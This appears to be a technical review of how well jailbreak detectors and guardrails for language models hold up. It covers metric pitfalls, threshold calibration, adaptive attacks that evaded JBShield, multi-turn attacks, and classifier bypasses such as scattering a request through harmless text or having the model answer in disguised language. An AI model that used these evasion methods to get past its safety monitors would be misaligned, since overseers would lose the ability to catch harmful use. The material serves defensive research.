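Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten public guardrails on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Most of the new ones present a request as academic research or as part of a company's business. The table shows the share of prompts that six of the guardrails classified correctly:

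| Guardrail | Published prompts | New prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |

Young suggests that some guardrails may have been trained on the published prompts (contamination). But 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that flagged nothing would correctly classify about 38 percent of the published prompts and 7 percent of the new ones, a drop of about 32 points without any change in its behavior.

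Young's totals are enough to estimate recall, which avoids this problem. LlamaGuard-3-8B flagged about one in five harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall did fall, from about 90 percent on the published prompts to about a third on the new ones. The margin of error for the new set is about 8 points either way, far too small to explain that fall.

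Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost the least accuracy, and Young concludes that it generalizes best. However, it was wrong about nearly half of the prompts in both sets. A filter that flagged everything would do even better by this measure, because its accuracy would rise from 62 to 93 percent.

This guardrail also answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1 percent of its replies, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6 percent. Such replies may explain why the paper gives two different miss rates for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, 12.5 and 51 percent, since the lower figure may count only harmful prompts that it explicitly approved.

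Contamination may explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but the new prompts are also subtler. Published prompts varied widely in difficulty, so publication alone does not make a prompt easy to classify. Taken together, the ten guardrails misclassified 57 percent of a collection of jailbreaks that users had shared in 2022 and 2023. On the mostly blunt requests in JailbreakBench, the error rate was between 9 and 28 percent, depending on the category.

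Some of the new prompts are hardly attacks. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A chatbot should answer that question, but a guardrail that lets it through is marked as having missed an attack. In another, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guardrail trained to detect violence and crime can't be expected to enforce a shop's returns policy. Young also acknowledges a possible bias toward kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

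Accuracy can also depend on the wording of the classification instruction. Across seven versions of the instruction, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 percent, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one percentage point.

Young concedes that the experiment cannot prove contamination. A researcher could test for it by writing new prompts that match the published ones in style and subject. If Qwen3Guard did much worse on the new prompts, contamination would be the likely reason. For now, the result shows that a high score on published prompts is a poor guide to how a guardrail handles requests with a plausible professional excuse.

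### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

Suppose a detector gives every attack of one type the same score, which is higher than the scores of 92 out of 100 harmless prompts. Its AUROC for that type is 0.92. If an operator can accept only five false alarms on those 100 prompts, the threshold has to be above the attacks' score, and recall is zero. If the operator can accept eight, recall is 100 percent.

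In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in real detectors. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, running them on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against twelve attack families. They focused mostly on MTK, which uses an Isolation Forest, the same algorithm as TRIAD's trigger.

MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks them by how close their hidden states are to the prompt's. It then averages the ranks of the k nearest harmless ones:

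r = (k + 1)/2 + (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_k)/k

Here m_j is the number of malicious reference prompts ranked ahead of the j-th harmless one. If the three nearest harmless prompts rank first, third and fourth, the values of m are 0, 1 and 1, and r is 2 + 2/3, or about 2.67. The Isolation Forest then searches for prompts whose averages change unusually from layer to layer.

The researchers set a threshold that should flag 5 percent of real users' harmless prompts. These are some of MTK's results at that threshold:

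| Attack | Model | AUROC | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailJudge | Mistral | 0.918 | 55.0% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |

The first and last rows have the same AUROC, but MTK caught more than half of the attacks in one row and 0.2 percent in the other. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4 percent of SAA attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4 percent, and all of them at 7.6 percent.

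SAA adds a string of text to a harmful request. Removing the string from a varied set of SAA prompts raised detection on Llama-3 from 0.7 to 96.9 percent, so MTK can recognize the requests themselves. On three of the four models, including Llama-3, the string made MTK's rankings look even less malicious than those of ordinary harmless prompts. The Isolation Forest responds to anything unusual, malicious or not, and these prompts were not quite unusual enough to be flagged.

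A limit of 1 percent is closer to what a large service would need. At that limit, no internal detector caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average across the twelve families. MTK caught 17.4 percent on Llama-3, despite an average AUROC of 0.962.

The researchers also tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. On Llama-2 its average AUROC was only 0.574, against 0.935 for MTK, but at the 1 percent limit it caught 17.1 percent of attacks while MTK caught 12.5 percent. Perplexity flagged every SAA prompt but did badly on fluent ones. A detector with an AUROC near chance can therefore be the better choice when false alarms must be rare, or a useful addition to a stronger detector.

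These figures count all attack prompts, including those that would have failed, so a missed attack does not necessarily lead to harm. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automatic judge had classified as harmful, only 3 contained harmful information that someone could act on.

### Thresholds carried over to new data

The results above use a threshold set on real users' prompts, but developers often use tidier data. Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5 percent. They then applied these thresholds to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the results for Llama-2. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states.

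| Detector | False positives, Dolly threshold | Attacks flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks flagged, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |

With the Dolly threshold, MTK had high recall but produced nearly five times the intended number of false alarms. Its false positive rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6 to 27.2 percent across the four models. Correcting the threshold eliminated most of the excess false alarms but lowered MTK's recall on Llama-2 by about 40 points.

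Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on them produces more false alarms. The small number of Dolly prompts was not the cause, because a threshold set on equally few ToxicChat prompts produced fewer false alarms. MTK and the linear probe give Dolly prompts lower scores partly because their harmless reference data included other Dolly prompts. Thresholds carried over better, though not perfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts.

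A threshold set on harmless prompts controls false alarms only while users behave as they did in the calibration data, and it does not guarantee how many attacks will be caught. *Conf-Guard* sets its threshold on example attacks instead, so it does not control false alarms.

### Adding examples of a new attack

An operator who discovers a new attack might add examples of it to the detector's reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK by replacing 200 malicious reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA. For comparison, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time to keep the intended false positive rate at 5 percent. The table gives the share of attacks flagged:

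| Model | SAA, ordinary prompts added | SAA, similar prompts added | Other families, ordinary prompts added | Other families, SAA-like prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the examples fixed the gap but modestly reduced detection of other attacks. On Mistral, they did not help against SAA and severely reduced detection of most other families. An operator who updates this kind of detector therefore has to repeat the old tests as well as run the new one.

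On Mistral, SAA detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent when only the random choice of reference prompts changed. Among about 50 random versions, MTK's published settings had the highest average AUROC on three of the four models and the second highest on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but results from a single version could make a detector look more dependable than it is.

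### Attackers who know the detector

JBShield, a detector from 2025, calculates two scores from a model's hidden states, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds, so an attacker can evade it by keeping either score below its threshold. Its developers calibrated it with 30 examples from each known attack family and reported that none of the attacks adapted to it succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

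Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built a stronger attack, and JBShield detected about 0 percent of the resulting prompts. The rate is this low partly because the attack program kept revising each prompt until JBShield stopped flagging it or the attempts ran out. The number of harmful answers is more informative. In the attack's best setting, the program produced candidate prompts for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 53.4 percent of those (about 47) both escaped detection and got a harmful answer. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples did not fix the weakness.

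Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses the Mahalanobis distance, as TRIAD does. RTV starts with the refusal direction at each of three layers, which is the difference between the model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts at that layer. It then measures how closely the hidden states of a new prompt's last five tokens align with the direction at each layer, which gives 15 numbers.

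RTV then measures the distance from two averages, one for harmless prompts and one for plainly harmful ones, and keeps the smaller:

score = min(D_harmless, D_harmful)

With the threshold at 4.71, a prompt at distances of 6 and 5 from the two averages scores 5 and sets off the alarm. A plainly harmful request might be at distances of 9 and 2, and its score of 2 would not. RTV leaves such requests to the model, which should refuse them anyway. It is meant to detect prompts that, like those used to attack JBShield, resemble neither kind.

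The calibration used 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, and no jailbreaks. The table compares the two detectors on Llama-3-8B, with RTV's false positive rate set at 5 percent:

| Attack | Flagged by JBShield | Flagged by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Attack made against JBShield | about 0% | 100% |
| SAA, DrAttack, Puzzler, Zulu and Base64 | 97–100% | 100% |
| IJP | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
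| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

RTV flagged all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, but Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying that attack and chose its layers partly because the attack left traces there. The nine standard attacks, at level 3 on the novelty scale, are a better test of how RTV handles unfamiliar attacks. RTV detected every prompt from five of them without being given any examples, whereas JBShield was given examples of each.

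It did worst on PAIR, an attack in which a language model refines a request over repeated attempts and produces natural-sounding prompts. The hidden states for these prompts are close to those for harmless ones. This weakness matters for multi-turn attacks because their messages usually sound natural too.

The threshold is also a reason for caution, because RTV caught 81.1 percent of the attacks on JBShield instead of all of them when Derya and Sunar lowered the false positive rate to 1 percent. They took all the harmless prompts for calibration and testing from Alpaca, another collection of instructions. Given what Tehabsim and colleagues found with Dolly, RTV would probably flag more than 5 percent of real users' prompts, and correcting that would lower its recall.

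Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its averages and threshold. Their two attacks succeeded on 4 and 7 of 100 requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The attacker faces a conflict because making the model less likely to refuse also changes the numbers that RTV checks. The successes came early, after an average of 181 steps in the stronger attack, so more steps of the same kind might not have helped much.

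This is a much better result than JBShield's, but with only 100 requests, the true rate for the stronger attack could be from about 3 to 14 percent. The result also comes from the developers' own test, and both attacks added calculated text to a request. PAIR got 42 percent of its prompts past RTV without being adapted to it. Some of those prompts might not have obtained a harmful answer, but an attacker who adapted PAIR to RTV could well succeed more than 7 percent of the time.

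*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that which of two safeguards looked stronger depended on the attack. One kind of automated attack got past a guard model in 3 percent of attempts and past a written safety instruction in 75 percent. An attack driven by a language model tried far fewer versions of each request, yet it got past the guard model in 19 percent of attempts and past the instruction in only 7 percent.

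In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attackers defeated all 12 published defenses tested, most of them in over 90 percent of attempts. In the original evaluations, most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero. The researchers still consider detectors useful against less sophisticated attackers.

### Lessons for TRIAD's distance step

RTV is the closest experimental test of this part of TRIAD, since both use the Mahalanobis distance with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage and neither needs jailbreaks to calculate it. RTV's success shows that such a distance can expose unfamiliar attacks. But it measures something much more specific:

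| | RTV | TRIAD |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the distance | 15 measures of alignment with refusal | Full text and image embeddings, plus behavioral data |
| Reference points | Harmless and plainly harmful prompts | Ordinary conversation |
| Labeled harmful prompts | Needed to find the refusal direction | Not needed for the distance |
| Basis for the alarm | Distance of one prompt | Distance, anomaly score and acceleration over turns |

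Much of RTV's success may come from the numbers it uses. According to Derya and Sunar, earlier researchers had already defeated detectors that applied the Mahalanobis distance to raw hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers. Those attackers had more access to the model than someone typing prompts would, but TRIAD may have a similar weakness because its embeddings are also long, general-purpose lists of numbers. TRIAD may also lack the conflict that makes RTV hard to evade, because its embeddings describe the user's input rather than the model's tendency to refuse.

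RTV also shows that shrinkage can't fully make up for a lack of data. With only 10 calibration prompts of each kind for its 15 numbers, the threshold rose to 11.03 and detection fell from 100 to 79.3 percent. Using 20 prompts of each kind restored detection. You proposes shrinkage for cases with far more coordinates than examples, where the formula would still produce a distance, but the distance might not be useful.

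### From single prompts to mixed conversations

The problem with AUROC applies to any detector that turns a score into an alarm. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that an Isolation Forest trained on harmless image-and-text inputs kept an AUROC of about 0.88 or more on unfamiliar attacks, while a classifier trained on known attacks failed on them. The Isolation Forest uses four numbers that describe how the model combines image and text, so it avoids the high-dimensional embeddings that may weaken TRIAD's trigger. The comparison supports training on harmless data, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 could still miss every attack at any false positive rate below 12 percent.

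Detectors can also perform poorly on particular attacks that use images. Jing and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on six collections of such attacks. Its AUROC ranged from 0.95 on one collection to 0.66 on SIUO, where the image and text are unsafe only in combination.

A poorly set threshold does more damage in multi-turn conversations because false alarms add up over the turns. MTK's lowest false-alarm rate with the Dolly threshold was 11.6 percent. At that rate per turn, a detector with independent errors would interrupt 71 percent of harmless ten-turn conversations. Errors within a conversation are probably correlated, which would lower this figure, but an operator would still have to set the threshold on whole conversations.

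A guardrail's ranking on single prompts may not hold for multi-turn conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes a test on 750 gradually escalating attacks by people and 222 ordinary conversations of the same length. Small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had both reached an AUROC of about 1.0 on machine-made conversations. On the test with human attacks, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, but Qwen3Guard, which had the largest drop in Young's test, stayed at 0.997. The human attacks came from a published collection, so Qwen3Guard could have been trained on them. The harmless conversations came from a different source, which may also have made them easier to tell apart from the attacks.

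Language models themselves can also appear safer in short tests than in long ones. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three open models nearly always responded safely to the first message, but the share of safe responses fell to as little as 15 percent in longer conversations. The experiment covered only two harmful goals and did not test detectors.

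RTV's resistance to adaptive attackers is the result least likely to carry over to multi-turn, image-and-text attacks. The hidden states of a prompt's last tokens can reflect earlier turns, so RTV could in principle check a whole conversation, but its two averages come from single prompts. An attacker in a conversation can also change approach after each refusal. Images add another difficulty because attackers can adjust pixels by tiny amounts, while they can change text only by whole tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that automated attacks of this kind are still less reliable on text than on images, so an attacker who could add a picture might evade RTV more easily than the text-only tests suggest.

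## Tests that train on earlier attacks and test on later ones

Random splits give a detector an advantage it would not have in use. Suppose someone posts a role-play jailbreak in March and other users post fifty variations of it by December. If researchers shuffle all the prompts and set aside a tenth for testing, the training data will contain prompts similar to almost every test prompt, including some written months later. A detector running in March could have been trained on only the original. Splitting the attacks by date removes this advantage, so it tests prediction more directly.

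Malware researchers have measured how much a detector's score changes when it is tested on later data instead of a random split. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, tested a detector called Drebin on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10 percent of them malicious. With random splits, its F1 score was 0.85. When it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, the score was 0.47. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training set, since Drebin trained on 90 percent of the data from all five years in the random splits.

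Kan and colleagues also warn against taking harmless and malicious examples from different periods. A detector can then tell them apart by age, for example because newer apps use functions that did not exist earlier. A jailbreak dataset would have the same flaw if its harmless prompts mentioned newer products than its attacks did.

Later attacks may also be copies of earlier ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, measured the effects of date and novelty separately. One detector found 100 percent of attacks with a random split, and 99.5 percent when it trained on the earliest 70 percent of each attack family and was tested on the latest 30 percent. When the researchers left a whole family out of training, detection fell to an average of 76 percent with the random split and 70 percent with the split by date. Most of the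 difficulty came from new families, so the difficulty of a chronological test depends on how much attackers changed their methods during the period it covers.

Such a test also includes only attacks that became public, and it dates them by when they were posted, so a jailbreak used privately in January and posted in June counts as a June attack. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied more than 2 million conversations from public collections and found that the complexity of users' attempts stayed about the same over time. But they identified jailbreaks by toxic language, so a polite multi-turn attack would count as an ordinary conversation. They also acknowledge that more advanced attackers could break the pattern.

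### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. All are single text messages. The harmless prompts come from WildChat and cover the same months as the attacks, so a detector can't separate the two by age.

About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing websites. The other 3,000 are simulated. The researchers took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten for each day. About half the draws favored prompts with the most votes, to represent novices, and the other half favored prompts that were gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each prompt drawn.

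Researchers trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks using only the first month of data, then left it unchanged. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over the next nine months. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1 percent, its recall was 95.8 percent over the whole test period and 94.5 percent in the last month.

This decline would probably be larger if all the later attacks were new. Popular prompts stayed in the simulation, so a prompt from the training month could return in December with a different harmful request. Separate results for prompts that first appeared after the training month would show how much the repeats reduced the decline.

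The researchers then had each week's detector label the new prompts as attacks or harmless, and trained the next week's version on those labels as if they were correct. At the same false positive rate, recall rose to 99.7 percent, the same as with human labels. This works when attacks change gradually, because a detector that recognizes a slightly altered jailbreak learns the alteration and is better prepared for the next one. If it misses the jailbreak, the next version learns to treat that jailbreak as harmless.

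The first month of human labels was therefore important. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 0.3 percent:

| Initial human-labeled data | Retraining | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

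Retraining the detector on its own labels gave almost no benefit when it started with only a week of data and was retrained infrequently. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, retraining on these labels lowered recall from 98.0 percent to 97.5 percent with weekly updates and to 96.3 percent with updates every two months.

Self-labeling would also be harder on a real service. Attacks made up 17 percent of the prompts in this test. With recall of 99.7 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about 1 in 200 prompts that the detector labels as attacks is harmless. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about half of the prompts labeled as attacks would be harmless, and the detector would train on those mistakes.

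### Finding new attacks without labels

Piet and colleagues expected self-labeling to fail against a completely new kind of attack, so they built a second system, called active monitoring, that needs no labeled jailbreaks. It considers only prompts whose answers a moderation filter has classified as harmful. A language model then separates the harmful request from the text around it. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into that text, one at a time, and submits each resulting prompt to a small model, Mistral-7B.

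The ten requests cover ten kinds of harm. If the text is a reusable jailbreak, the answers should contain many of these kinds. If the original prompt was a long violent story, the model may ignore each inserted request and write about violence every time. The monitor therefore counts the kinds of harm in the answers and flags the text as a jailbreak if it finds at least five.

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the monitor caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The retrained detector caught 99.8 percent of all jailbreaks at that rate. The order was reversed for two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. The table counts only prompts that produced harmful answers:

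| Unfamiliar attack | Retrained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The detector that caught nearly all the later attacks in the dataset missed at least 86 percent of the AutoDAN and GCG attacks. The later attacks it caught were mostly at levels 1 and 2 on the novelty scale, while AutoDAN and GCG are at level 3. Researchers published GCG in mid-2023, during the period the dataset covers, but the dataset includes only jailbreaks written by people. Which attacks a dataset includes can therefore matter more than their dates.

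Active monitoring starts after the model has given a harmful answer, so it gives no early warning. It can still help analysts find a new jailbreak and add it to the detector's training data before many others use it. It misses jailbreaks written for one specific request. Many multi-turn attacks are probably of this kind, since each message leads toward one goal and there is no fixed text into which the monitor could insert a different goal.

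### Preparing for attacks that do not yet exist

Retraining of this kind begins only after someone has used a new attack. The same is true of *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which updates a guardrail as waves of unfamiliar attacks arrive, and of a production guardrail described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). To prepare earlier, developers need some idea what future attacks will look like. One hypothesis is that new attacks mostly recombine older techniques, such as role play, encoding and splitting a task into parts. Thirty techniques can form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, and a program could generate examples of them all before any attacker did.

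Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this idea in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. They used GPT-4o to extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks, including disguising requests as computer code, putting them in the past tense and hiding words in pictures made of text characters. A second language model, the attacker, used these strategies to write prompts for 4,000 harmful requests and sent the prompts to RR, a model already trained to resist jailbreaks.

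When a prompt failed, the attacker analyzed the failure and revised the strategy or invented another. The researchers also trained the attacker on its successes. They then trained RR to refuse the prompts that had worked, mixing in ordinary conversations to keep it helpful, and repeated the cycle once.

After the first cycle of training, the attacker succeeded on 73 percent of requests against the original RR. The defender's training eventually reduced the attacker's success rate to 7 percent. Fictional scenarios and role play fell from about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first cycle to less than 5 percent in the second, while technical language and indirect questions became more common.

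The test requests were new, but the same attacker program produced both the training and test attacks, so the 7 percent figure is evidence at level 1 or 2. The researchers also chose five test attacks from outside the ten papers. These are unfamiliar to the defender, but two of them, AutoPrompt and UAT, are older than all ten papers, so success against them would not show that the method can anticipate future attacks.

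One result supports the hypothesis. In the second cycle, the attacker proposed a series of indirect, technical questions that closely resembles an advanced multi-turn attack not in the ten papers. However, the attacker was a version of DeepSeek-R1, and its original training data may have included descriptions of such attacks. It could have reproduced the strategy from that data instead of deriving it from the attacks in the papers.

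A chronological test could address this problem. The developers would take techniques only from attacks published before a cutoff date, and use a language model whose training data ended before that date to combine them. They would then train a model to refuse the combinations and test it on attacks published after the cutoff. Comparing it with a second model, trained on the same number of unaltered older attacks, would show whether recombination itself helped.

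The hypothesis would be doubtful if many later attacks could not be described as combinations of techniques on the original list. This is a real test only if the list is specific, because every attack would fit an entry such as "mislead the model." One check is whether someone who has only an attack's description can write a prompt that works in the same way. The hypothesis would also be less plausible if each new group of attacks kept adding techniques to the list at the same rate, since a limited stock should eventually run out.

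If the model trained on combinations did no better against later attacks than the comparison model, recombination would have little practical value, even if it described the attacks well. The test would need separate results for each attack family, because the model might do well on the many later attacks that reuse role play and badly on the few that work differently.

Some attacks already appear to be exceptions. GCG calculates a string of text that makes a model comply, which is hard to describe as a mixture of role play and persuasion. New kinds of input also bring new techniques. Combining techniques from attacks on text-only models would not produce calculated changes to an image's pixels. Recombination may therefore work better for new conversations that use familiar methods than for the first attacks on a new kind of system.

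### Detecting a new source in a stream of attacks

Developers who cannot anticipate a new attack method may still be able to notice when attackers start using it. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that takes a stream made up entirely of attack prompts and tests whether one of the known attack methods, which they call sources, could have produced the recent prompts. It does not judge whether a single prompt is an attack.

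The test uses conformal scores, which come from ranking a new item among known examples. Suppose an operator has 99 example prompts from one attack method. The detector reduces the hidden state for each prompt to at most 32 numbers and calculates its Mahalanobis distance from that method's average, with the same shrinkage as TRIAD. If the new prompt comes from the same method as the examples, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 places in the ranking by distance. The chance that it is among the five most distant is therefore 5 percent, whatever shape the data have. The score for attack method k is

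p_k = (1 + number of examples at least as distant as the new prompt) / (number of examples + 1)

If four of the 99 examples are at least as distant, p_k is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p_k is evidence that the prompt did not come from method k. To add up the evidence, the detector takes −log p_k, which is 3.0 when p_k is 0.05 and 0.7 when p_k is 0.5. For prompts that do come from method k, −log p_k averages about 1.

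The main version, Persist-3, averages this evidence over the last ten prompts, separately for each known method, and keeps the smallest average. It raises an alarm when that average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row. One experiment used a threshold of 2.386. If the averages for two known methods are 4.0 and 0.9, the prompts fit the second method well and there is no alarm. If the averages are 4.0 and 3.1, the prompts fit neither method.

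The three-prompt rule helps prevent false alarms when an attacker switches between known methods. Suppose a prompt gives evidence of 0.9 against its own method and 4.0 against the other. When the last ten prompts contain five from each method, both averages are 2.45, just over the threshold. One prompt earlier or later, the smaller average is 2.14, so both averages exceed the threshold at only one prompt and the alarm doesn't go off. Real evidence varies more than this, and such switches cause some false alarms.

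The false alarm guarantee applies when the last 12 prompts all come from one known method. The probability of an alarm at a given moment is then at most

exp(−2 · 10.98 · (τ − μ)² / b²)

Here τ is the threshold, μ is the average evidence against the method actually in use, b is the logarithm of the number of examples plus one, and 10.98 reflects the overlap between the three sets of ten prompts. With 99 examples, a threshold of 2.386 and an average of 1, the limit is about 14 percent. This guarantee is weak, and the detector did much better in the experiments.

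The guarantee holds only if the examples and the new prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution and the operator fixes the detector and threshold before the stream begins. An attacker who revises each prompt after a refusal breaks the independence assumption. The threshold must also be higher than μ, which the operator can only estimate. The formula applies to a single moment, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a long stream can be larger.

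Qian and colleagues tested the method with eleven kinds of attack on four open models, leaving out one kind at a time. In the main test of delay, each stream had 40 prompts from a known method, followed by 40 from the omitted one. The table compares Persist-3 with a version that raises an alarm at the first crossing and with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream:

| Detector | New sources detected | Average delay | False alarms, one known method | False alarms, switch between known methods |
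|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 46.6% | 8.9 prompts | 0% | 3.5% |
| First crossing | 37.6% | 7.5 prompts | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| SR-DKW | 69.3% | 12.2 prompts | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The delays include only the streams in which the detector detected the new source, and Persist-3 missed more than half. Even with 500 prompts from the new source, Persist-3 detected 45.8 percent of new sources and SR-DKW 64.8 percent, under a stricter limit on false alarms. CUSUM, the method that SafeDream uses, detected none once its threshold was adjusted for long streams.

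The farther a new attack was from the nearest known one, the more reliably it was detected, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven kinds of attack. A second theorem explains why. If the average evidence against every known method is above the threshold, the chance of detection approaches 100 percent as the detector averages over more prompts. If the new attack resembles even one known method, the theorem does not guarantee detection. This may be acceptable if existing defenses against that method also stop the new attack, but a small change can be enough to get an attack past a filter.

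The experiment is at level 3 because it leaves out a whole attack method, but it does not order the attacks by date. Unlike in the experiment, an operator would first need something else to remove ordinary prompts, which come from no known attack method and so could also set off the alarm. Different attackers also use different methods at the same time, and Persist-3 gave a false alarm in 61 percent of streams that switched between known methods every five prompts. The operator would probably have to sort the prompts by account, and an attacker could respond by using many accounts.

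Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 to see how many more an existing filter could stop with the help of an alarm. The filter, MTK, alone stopped 39.7 percent of the attacks that had originally succeeded. If every prompt after a Persist-3 alarm went to a stricter review that never failed, the total would rise to 47.1 percent. The review would stop about seven originally successful attacks for every 100 additional prompts it handled.

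A delay of nine prompts is long for multi-turn attacks, many of which finish in five turns. A detector could instead treat each conversation as one item in the stream. If the delay stayed the same, it would detect a new method after about nine conversations, too late to protect those but early enough to warn the operator about later ones.

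## Records from filters in use

Attacks are much rarer on a public service than in most tests, so the same error rates produce a much larger share of false alarms. Nobody knows exactly how rare attacks are, so the calculations below assume that 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack.

### How many alarms would be genuine

On its main benchmark, SafeDream caught 88.7 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.9 percent of harmless conversations. At these rates, in 10,000 conversations with one attack among them, it would raise about 790 false alarms (9,999 × 0.079), and about one alarm in 890 would be genuine. Catching every attack would improve this only to about one in 791.

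In general, the share of alarms that are genuine is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of conversations that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. The table uses this formula to find the highest false positive rate that an operator could accept, with recall at 88.7 percent:

| Genuine alarms wanted | If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack | If 1 in 10,000 is an attack |
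|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.8% | 0.88% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.80% | 0.080% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.089% | 0.0089% |

If 1 in 10,000 conversations is an attack, SafeDream's false positive rate of 7.9 percent would have to fall about a hundredfold for one alarm in ten to be genuine. The rate on real traffic could be higher or lower. The harmless conversations that Yan and colleagues used share the attacks' topics, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary traffic, but GPT-4o wrote them, so they are probably tidier than real users' conversations.

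The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm ended the conversation, SafeDream would cut off about one harmless conversation in 13. If an alarm only triggered a closer check, most users would notice a short delay at most. People could not do all the checking, because the 790 false alarms for each attack present would take 26 hours to review at two minutes per conversation.

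A second automatic filter could remove most of the false alarms. If it caught 90 percent of the attacks that reached it and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the harmless conversations, about 0.8 of the 790 false alarms would remain. The two filters together would have about an 80 percent chance of catching the attack, and half of the final alarms would be genuine. But the second filter receives only conversations that the first one flagged, so it is likely to make more frequent errors on them than on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless ones, 16 false alarms would remain for each attack present.

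### A two-stage filter on real traffic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tested this arrangement on its own users' traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that covers only requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The previous version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a request through a longer harmless text, and past the reply classifier by having the model answer in disguised language. Such tricks can make the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one attack and to 32.3 percent under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

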